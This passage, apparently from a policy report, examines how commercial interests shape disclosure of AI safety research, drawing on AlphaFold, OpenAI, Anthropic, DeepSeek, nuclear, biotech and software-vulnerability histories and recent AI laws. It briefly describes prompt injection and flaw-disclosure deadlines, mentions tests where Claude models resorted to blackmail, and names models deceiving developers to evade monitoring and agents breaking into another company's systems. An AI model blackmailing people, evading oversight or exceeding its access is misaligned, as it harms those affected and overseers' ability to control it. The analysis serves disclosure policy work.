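The complaint extends beyond Google. In June 2024, about a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to let former staff warn the public about risks. They wrote that AI companies held substantial private information about their systems' limits, their safeguards and the level of risk (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

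### AlphaFold, from open release to dispersal

DeepMind's rules for AlphaFold changed as the project became more valuable. The system predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked on this problem since the 1970s, and determining a single structure by experiment could take months or years.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021 with its code, and opened a public database that grew to more than 200 million predictions. It also founded a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, to use the research to discover drugs. By the time *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, Isomorphic had partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs, which made it more useful to Isomorphic.

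This time the paper outlined the method but did not include the code. Academics could use a website that limited the number of predictions a day and did not let them test most of their own potential drugs, while Isomorphic had the full system. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, openly gave a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery.

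More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that nobody could properly check or build on the results. One of the paper's own referees, Roland Dunbrack, complained that he had not received the code. DeepMind promised to release it within six months and did so in November 2024. Academics could also apply for the model's weights, but only for non-commercial use.

The protest worked partly because everyone could see that the paper had been published without its code, which the journal normally expects authors to share. Scientists cannot organise a similar campaign over a safety test they do not know about.

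When the Financial Times reported DeepMind's tighter rules in 2025, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily again. DeepMind had already released AlphaFold 3 much less readily. Abildgaard's company builds AI tools for science, so she benefits from open research and also competes with the large laboratories for attention.

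DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, including projects built on Gemini, and nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, first joined a Google group working on AI coding and then announced that he was going to Anthropic. Kohli said that DeepMind had spent nine years pursuing "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that the strategy had evolved.

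The break-up may have done little harm to biology. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the database and prediction website are still available and that outside researchers have reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, a University of Maryland biologist who co-founded the contest where AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy, said he was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on after achieving its goal. He also said that several related problems were far from solved, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works.

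Moult does not work for Google, and his view is plausible. But outsiders could continue the work largely because DeepMind had published so much of it. If a company dispersed a team before publishing, outsiders would have much less to build on.

### OpenAI's economic research

Unlike AlphaFold 3's code, which had obvious commercial value, research on whether AI will destroy jobs is of almost no commercial use to a rival laboratory, and it does not help criminals. A company that withholds such research therefore needs a reason other than competition or misuse.

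In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) notes that the claim came from four unnamed sources. The story did name one economist, Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in a farewell message about a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had also left.

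Cunningham's message is more credible because he wrote it for colleagues who could judge whether it was true, but the public knows it only through Wired's sources. He now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and METR's *Tom Cunningham* mentions that he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore not blocking all of its economists' work. The accusation is that it favoured convenient results, and testing that would require a list of the studies it did not publish.

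OpenAI said that it had only widened the team's scope. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* describes a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is a reasonable ambition, but it could easily work against disclosure. A former OpenAI policy researcher said anonymously that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If reviewers applied that standard consistently, they would delay publication of the problems that nobody knows how to solve, which are the ones where outside help would be most valuable.

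Miles Brundage had raised a milder version of the complaint a year earlier. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team when he left in October 2024 and moved its economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Brundage wrote that some limits on publication were reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. His criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's grievance because, by his own account, he had helped write several versions of the policy.

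### Safety research that stays inside

A lot of safety work never gets far enough for a manager to block it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, wrote after leaving in 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work was unpublished. He thought the company should release more of it. He was not on a safety team, so he may not have known why the work went unpublished, but he was otherwise warm about OpenAI and had no obvious reason to invent the criticism.

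Most of this silence probably has an innocent explanation. Adjusting a filter to catch more requests for help with self-harm improves safety, but the change may be too small or too specific to the product to interest a journal. Writing a paper about it could take weeks that the engineer would rather spend fixing the next fault. Publishing some results would help attackers. Staff may also have met no resistance to publishing. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until the company disbanded it in 2024, said that the team was mostly free to publish.

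Knowledge also spreads without papers, because researchers in the same city talk to each other and change jobs. This does little to help a university in another country or a laboratory in China, which may spend months rediscovering a fault or a fix that several companies already know about. The loss is the same whether a company suppressed the result or its researchers were too busy to write it up, but the remedies differ. If they were too busy, the company could give them time and credit for short reports.

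### Anthropic's stated policy

Anthropic's public position, as Albergotti reported in 2024, was that it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. This policy roughly separates warnings from instructions, and it does not present a commercial secret as a safety measure.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. They consistently told him that the company did not consider better models and products to be research and kept them private, but published safety work because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He was then reporting their promises rather than his own experience. He also says that he received special treatment and does not know whether another researcher would get the same assurances.

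Anonymous accounts from two other Anthropic researchers suggest that "all" is an exaggeration. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", though teams weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, but their accounts are less flattering than the official line, which makes them more believable.

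Anthropic published its tests in which Claude models resorted to blackmail, and bad press followed. A company that wanted only favourable results would hardly have published them. The policy is hardest to apply to work that improves both safety and performance, such as better ways of supervising a model. Outsiders cannot check how the company classifies such work, because they do not see the research it treats as a capability finding.

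### What the referees asked of DeepSeek

In all these cases, the employer decides what the public may read. DeepSeek also submitted its R1 model to outside peer review. Eight referees examined the paper before *Nature* published it in September 2025, and the journal released their comments with the authors' replies. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through this process.

According to an editorial in *Nature*, the referees noticed a lack of information about safety tests, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek added a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how R1 compared with competing models. It rated R1 as moderately safe without additional screening, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when a separate system screened the conversations. It also acknowledged that users who got around the safeguards could obtain dangerous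 plans, and that R1's stronger reasoning could make those plans more practical.

The referees also asked whether R1 had seen the test questions during training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no company disclosed enough about this. DeepSeek described how it had tried to remove test questions from the training data. It also added results on tests published after the model's release. In response to other comments, it toned down language that made the model sound human. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model may have included text written by other AI systems.

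The referees had to take that last answer largely on trust because the training data was still private. The model was already public, so they could not have delayed its release, but they did get the company to explain its safety, which it had no legal duty to do. A year earlier, Dunbrack had refereed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the same journal and had asked for the code but not received it. *Nature* published the paper anyway, so a referee's request has force only if the editors are willing to reject a paper from a famous laboratory.

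## Nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and software flaws: how openness changed

In 1940 the editors of American physics journals agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission because they feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. In 1954 Congress opened much of the same research to companies that wanted to build power stations. Commercial interest led to more openness in that case, but in genetic engineering it took research beyond the reach of the safety rules, and in software it gave companies a reason to keep quiet about flaws until outsiders began to publish them.

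### Szilard's attempt at silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to England to escape the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the early 1930s. If a particle broke up an atomic nucleus and released two more particles, each of those could break up another nucleus, and so on. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard took out a British patent on the idea and persuaded the government to keep it secret. This was an unusual use of a patent, which normally makes an invention public, and British physicists suspected that he wanted to make money.

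In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Nobody yet knew whether the split released new neutrons. If each split released two, and both split further nuclei, the number of splits would double at every step. After about 80 steps, as many nuclei would have split as there are in a kilogram of uranium. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep such work secret.

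On 2 February Szilard wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, that he might soon propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect that Fermi would publish if they waited.

By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons, and the French reported theirs in *Nature*. The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal not to print them yet. At the end of the month, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

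The plan separated credit from publication, although the rule of priority normally ties them together. Leading physicists in America and Britain agreed to it, but Joliot refused in early April. He believed in openness between scientists, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might also lose the funding they needed to develop industrial nuclear power. They thought that a bomb was many years away and that copies of the papers would reach Germany anyway.

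The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that Joliot refused, apparently because of a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before some of the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot's first reply did complain that American results had already reached the press. But Weart, drawing on the physicists' letters and later interviews, shows that this was only one of his reasons.

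On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research on uranium. The French had published partly because they hoped for a commercial use and needed a public claim to raise money.

### The journals' agreement of 1940

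After the war began, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations in February 1940 and persuaded others to withhold their work, one paper at a time. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, because they had not yet established their reputations.

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. Szilard's proposed reactor needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons and turned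 to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication might also have changed very little, because Germany would still have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb.

Persuading authors one by one to withhold papers was unreliable. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a voluntary system for reviewing papers before publication. (Weart dates his proposal to about the beginning of June, and the Smyth Report dates it to April.) Editors sent papers that might be sensitive to Breit's committee, which circulated them by post and decided whether the journal could print them. Breit expected to publish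 the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit.

The Smyth Report judges the arrangement very successful, but conditions were unusually favourable. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and the defeat of France had persuaded many doubters. Most physicists soon joined secret war work and had little left to submit. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed from this that the Americans were working on a bomb.

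### State secrecy and an opening for industry

American press censorship was voluntary even in wartime, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The government could prosecute a scientist who gave a defence secret to a newspaper, but it was less clear whether it could prosecute the newspaper. A group of physicists ran into this uncertainty in early 1946, when they submitted a textbook on fission to the publisher McGraw-Hill. They insisted that any physicist could have worked out its contents from the Smyth Report and recent journals.

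Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category of "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Such information was secret from the start, even if a private researcher with no government contract discovered it. The government also owned the fissionable material, so a company could not run a power reactor even if it knew how to build one.

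By the early 1950s, equipment makers and some electricity companies wanted to enter the civilian nuclear power business, and President Eisenhower wanted the United States to lead the world in it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence, to patent civilian inventions and to apply for access to restricted data. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, to keep reviewing what it could declassify. Weapon designs remained secret, but much reactor research became public over the next few years.

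Openness about accident risks grew more slowly than openness about reactor designs. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the possible effects of a severe reactor accident, partly because companies and insurers needed to know how much one could cost. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths. In 1964 and 1965 the commission had the study revised for the bigger reactors companies were planning. The new estimates were worse, and the commission did not release them until 1973. It was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. Industry needed the commission to release designs, but alarming accident estimates could only make reactors harder to sell.

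Both the secrecy around fission research and its later opening would be hard to repeat in AI. Governments could control fission by controlling uranium and the plants that processed it, but anyone can copy released model weights for almost nothing, and AI researchers can post preprints without asking an editor. Reactor makers wanted the government's secrets because they had none of their own, whereas the leading AI companies already have many.

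### Asilomar and rules that followed public money

Genetic engineers warned the public about a possible danger before they had anything to sell. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. It can make a bacterium produce a useful substance such as human insulin. At a conference in 1973, scientists worried that they might accidentally make a harmless organism infectious, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) describes what happened next.

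In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel called on scientists to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended precautions based on each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to give NIH details of many experiments, and from 1978 an advisory committee debated changes to the rules in open meetings. Unlike the fission physicists, the biologists had paused experiments and kept publishing, so their methods and safety concerns became public at the same time.

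The guidelines at first applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. Congress considered several bills to close the gap. Two got through committee in 1977 and 1978 but never reached the floor. A milder 1980 bill would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering, and Congress did not act on it either.

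Meanwhile, recombinant DNA research had become commercially valuable. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published a method for copying genes in bacteria in November 1973. Stanford applied for a patent a year later, just within the American time limit, but because the paper was already public, the universities could no longer patent the method in most other countries. In 1976 Boyer and an investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs with the new techniques. The company filed patent applications and then let its scientists publish, which helped it recruit academics.

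Two legal changes in 1980 made such companies more attractive. In June the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things created by genetic engineering. In December the Bayh-Dole Act gave universities a general right to own and license inventions from federally funded research. Stanford received the Cohen-Boyer patent the same month, and hundreds of companies eventually bought a licence.

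### What the companies kept confidential

Most companies decided to follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily, according to Johnson, and many sent NIH information about their experiments for approval. In return, they wanted their secrets protected. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, argued that a law requiring disclosure without confidentiality would leave almost no prospect of a patent, and that the trade-secret exemption in freedom-of-information law did not protect companies adequately. The worry was reasonable, since publishing an invention before filing for a patent can destroy its novelty.

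The patent system rewarded companies for following the NIH guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that applicants could have their cases decided up to six months sooner if they certified that they complied with the guidelines. They were exempt from any part that would by its nature make them lose proprietary or patent rights. A company could therefore get a faster decision by taking the laboratory precautions, without accepting the disclosure duties that threatened its secrets.

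NIH's guidelines also allowed for confidentiality. Under the section on voluntary compliance in the 1994 edition (Federal Register, 1994), a company could ask NIH, before submitting information, whether the agency would have to release it. Confidentiality was still in dispute more than twenty years after the first guidelines, when the biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO, objected that a proposed revision would unlawfully publish trade secrets.

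The gap in the rules may have done little harm. Johnson reports that by 1982 many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. NIH had already exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. The public knew less about experiments in companies than about those in universities, but the company experiments probably posed little danger, though Congress could not have known this in 1977.

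AI companies pay for most of the advanced research in their field themselves, so a rule that applied only to government grants would leave out a larger share of the research than the NIH guidelines did. They also cannot rely on patents as Genentech could, which gives them more reason to keep their methods secret. The guidelines were meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, whereas many faults in AI systems appear only when people use the product. In biotechnology, the FDA examined products before they went on sale, but drug companies still left unfavourable trials out of the journals.

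### Software flaws and the invention of the deadline

Software companies in the 1980s and early 1990s often did nothing about security flaws reported to them. A flaw that nobody else knew about cost them no sales, and repairing it took engineers away from new products. In 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted the early internet, the American government funded a coordination centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT passed reports on to companies but usually published nothing until a patch was available, so a slow company's customers could remain unaware of a flaw for a long time.

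Impatient researchers and system administrators began to post full details of flaws, particularly on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Administrators who read the list could protect their own machines, and the publicity embarrassed companies into acting. Attackers also read the list, and in 2001 a security manager at Microsoft condemned the practice as "information anarchy".

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes after a set time, normally even if the company has done nothing. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed 90 days since 2014. DeepMind's researchers followed the same custom when they gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with their attack on ChatGPT.

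Coordinated disclosure makes information about risks public without exposing design information, so a company can keep its source code secret and still have a flaw published. It also does not depend on the company's honesty, because an outsider has found the flaw and decides when to publish it. It works less well for flaws that only the company can notice.

### Whether publication speeds up repair

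Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports about the same effect, with disclosure making a patch nearly two and a half times as likely.

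The increase applies to the chance that a company releases a patch on any given day if it has not already done so. If this chance is 1% while a flaw is secret, the company has a 36% chance of releasing a patch within 45 days. If publication on the first day raises the daily chance to 2.37%, the 45-day chance rises to 66%.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled. They suggest that CERT had better communication with the companies, and that the companies found its analysis of the flaws useful. Part of the benefit of coordinated disclosure may therefore come from having a competent intermediary rather than from the deadline.

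However, when a blogger plotted the team's raw data for 2001 to 2003 in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), publicly disclosed flaws took longer to repair than privately reported ones. This may be because researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and companies repaired those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

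That conclusion is doubtful. The blogger calls the model's quality very poor, and a later version gave 63% instead of 35%. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch comes sooner, as it does here for severe flaws, and the average coefficient for private reporting is also positive. Unless the data are coded the opposite way from how the blog describes, the model matches the raw plot, and private reports led to faster repairs.

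Another of the original findings is disputed. Arora and colleagues reported that open-source developers patched faster than companies that kept their code private, but *Is open source security a myth* (2011) compared 17 widely used software packages and found no significant difference. On balance, the evidence still suggests that publication speeds up repair, because the original studies followed flaws before and after they became public. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the data are more than twenty years old. Faster patching may not reduce harm, because attackers can use a published flaw before customers install the patch.

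### Proposals to report AI flaws in the same way

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 17%, mostly model developers, made clear which AI flaws people could report. Another 44% had a policy that did not mention AI. The remaining 39% either had no channel or rejected reports of AI flaws, so outright refusal seems rare and neglect much more common.

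In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "flaw" broadly as any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. They surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the person reporting the flaw had accessed it.

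Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even though one attack may work on several companies' models. Someone who discovers such an attack may have to fill in a different form for each company. If they tell only one, and that company keeps the report to itself, users of the other companies' models remain exposed.

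*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would pass on flaw reports through subscriptions organised by label. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. The paper also proposes a standard reporting form, and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

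FLARE-AI is a working attempt at part of this. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It asks the last question because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and it directs such reports elsewhere. The rest of the form requires as few as six answers. The user can then download a standard report or send it to any number of developers, agencies and databases at once.

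Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have promised to accept FLARE-AI reports. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, although the system does not store reports centrally. They leave open how long a company should have before a flaw becomes public, and say policymakers need to weigh researchers' incentives against the prevention of harm. Without a deadline, developers could receive better information through FLARE-AI while the public learns nothing about the flaws.

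### When a flaw has no patch

A 90-day limit is based on the assumption that the company can repair the flaw in about that time, but many AI flaws cannot be repaired that quickly. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant that reads the text follows them. The developer cannot simply remove the behaviour that the attacker exploits, because the assistant is useful for reading text and acting on it. Training and filters can make the attack fail more often.

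Suppose a developer reduces an attack's success rate from 80% to 5%. An attacker who can make 60 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone therefore has to decide how low the rate must be for the flaw to count as fixed, and the answer may differ between an assistant that summarises articles and one that can make payments.

Physical locks are a closer comparison than software. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher could offer no simple and completely effective fix short of giving up master keys. After publication, owners could decide whether the convenience was worth the risk, but burglars could learn the method too, and most owners could not replace their locks in 90 days.

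For a flaw like this, a deadline can force a warning even if it cannot guarantee a repair. When the deadline passes, the researcher could publish the failure rate and the affected uses but withhold the prompts. Customers could then require a person to approve each payment, for example. The developer could publish how often the attack still succeeds after its countermeasures. These disclosures would still give attackers a hint, so the case for publication is strongest when customers can act on the warning.

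Even a complete repair would not reach people who already run their own copies of a model. A flaw that affects several developers also makes the disclosure date harder to choose. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of an adequate response within 90 days, the chance that all five will be ready is only 33%. If any are not ready, the researcher has to either disclose the flaw and expose the slowest developer's customers, or delay and keep the other developers' customers waiting.

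None of this justifies a long delay for faults that attackers cannot exploit, such as an assistant's false claims to have checked its sources. The developer may want a few days to confirm the result, but waiting for a repair would only prolong the harm.

### The three histories compared

| | Nuclear fission | Recombinant DNA | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | Physicists who feared Germany (1939–40); industry and government (1954) | Scientists worried about accidents (1973–75); universities and companies seeking patents and profits (from 1974) | Independent researchers and administrators tired of waiting for repairs |
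| What became secret or public | Fission research became secret, then much reactor research became public | Methods stayed largely public; company experiments could remain confidential | Flaws became public, usually after a delay; source code could stay secret |
| What happened to safety information | The government published one accident study and held back a worse revision | Publicly funded laboratories had to report; companies could choose | Outsiders could force a company's flaws into the open |
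| Effect of commerce | More openness about design | Research moved outside the binding rules | Silence, until publication made silence costly |
| Where the likeness to AI fails | Governments could control the materials; AI companies already own their methods | Patents protected the products; the feared hazard shrank with experience | A patch can remove most software flaws, but many AI flaws only become less frequent |

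These three selected cases show how commerce can affect disclosure, but not how often it does. A historian who chose tobacco and civil aviation instead would produce a different table.

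## Legal duties that begin when a system is sold

Most duties under AI disclosure law begin when a developer puts a model on the market, or when the developer's computing power and revenue pass a set figure. Universities have to file hardly any reports, and small companies have to file few. This is almost the reverse of the American rules on recombinant DNA, which bound university laboratories that took public money but made compliance voluntary for companies.

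### Research under the European AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It depends on purpose, so a model that a university builds only for science stays outside the act even after other scientists start to use it.

The second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a company can rely on it while preparing a product. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Under the act, supplying a system for free still counts as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

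After release, the duties depend on the kind of model. Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation, which officials can request
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The public gets a document about the model only under the last of these duties. The technical documentation covers the architecture, training process and computing power, but for an ordinary general-purpose model it need not include safety test results.

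The act sets stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Their providers must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers that follow a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, also send the AI Office a safety report on each such model. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

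European officials may therefore learn far more than outside researchers, as the FDA did about antidepressants. The AI Act's confidentiality rules could make it hard to study AI safety reports the way Turner's team studied the FDA's files.

Developers of open-source models have fewer duties. A developer that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use does not have to prepare the documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for design information, most of which is already public, but a small open-source developer can still release a model without disclosing a bad test result.

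### What California makes public

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

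| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes | The public |
| A plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results, at or before release | No | Yes | The public |
| Summaries of the risk from models used internally, usually every three months | No | Yes | State officials |
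| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Yes | Yes | State officials |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold can therefore meet its publication duties without mentioning any tests. This could apply to the highly valued AI companies that have no revenue yet, if they train large enough models. Classification also lags behind growth, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

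The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most reportable incidents require a death, an injury or damage on this scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, if OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, the incident would be reportable only if it met that exception.

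Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government and, from January 2027, must publish an anonymised annual summary.

Developers may black out parts of a public document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The description should separate commercial reasons from safety reasons, which OpenAI did not do in its report on GPT-4. However, the rule applies only to documents the law requires, so a developer does not have to explain why it withheld a test it never had to report.

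An earlier draft of the law would have required outside auditors starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only requires large developers to say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as close to California's law, with a few important differences. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules.

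Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York and California laws use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds, but that only New York's expressly exempts universities engaged in academic research. The National Law Review adds that this exemption is conditional. The difference matters little today because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

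New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation in California and New York, with up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A company may still obey to avoid a public dispute with a state. The laws are also vulnerable, because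 an executive order by President Trump suggests several ways for the federal government to challenge them.

### What a company owes its shareholders

Securities law predates AI law and does not mention model safety. A start-up can raise money privately without publishing a prospectus. It may not defraud its investors, but it can keep what it tells them about its tests confidential. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus setting out the material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

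Investors can sue over a material omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake in its registration statement. Describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility is also risky. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders continue a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had warned that security failures could harm its business without mentioning one it had already found in its Google+ social network.

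The law protects people who might lose money on the shares, so it can miss harm to everyone else. If a fault in an AI system did $50 million of damage and Anthropic had to pay for all of it, that would be 0.3% of its revenue for that quarter. The same bill would bankrupt a start-up with sales of $5 million, but it has no public shareholders to warn. Small sums can still be material if they reveal something important about a business, such as a crime by its managers.

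### Anthropic's prospectus

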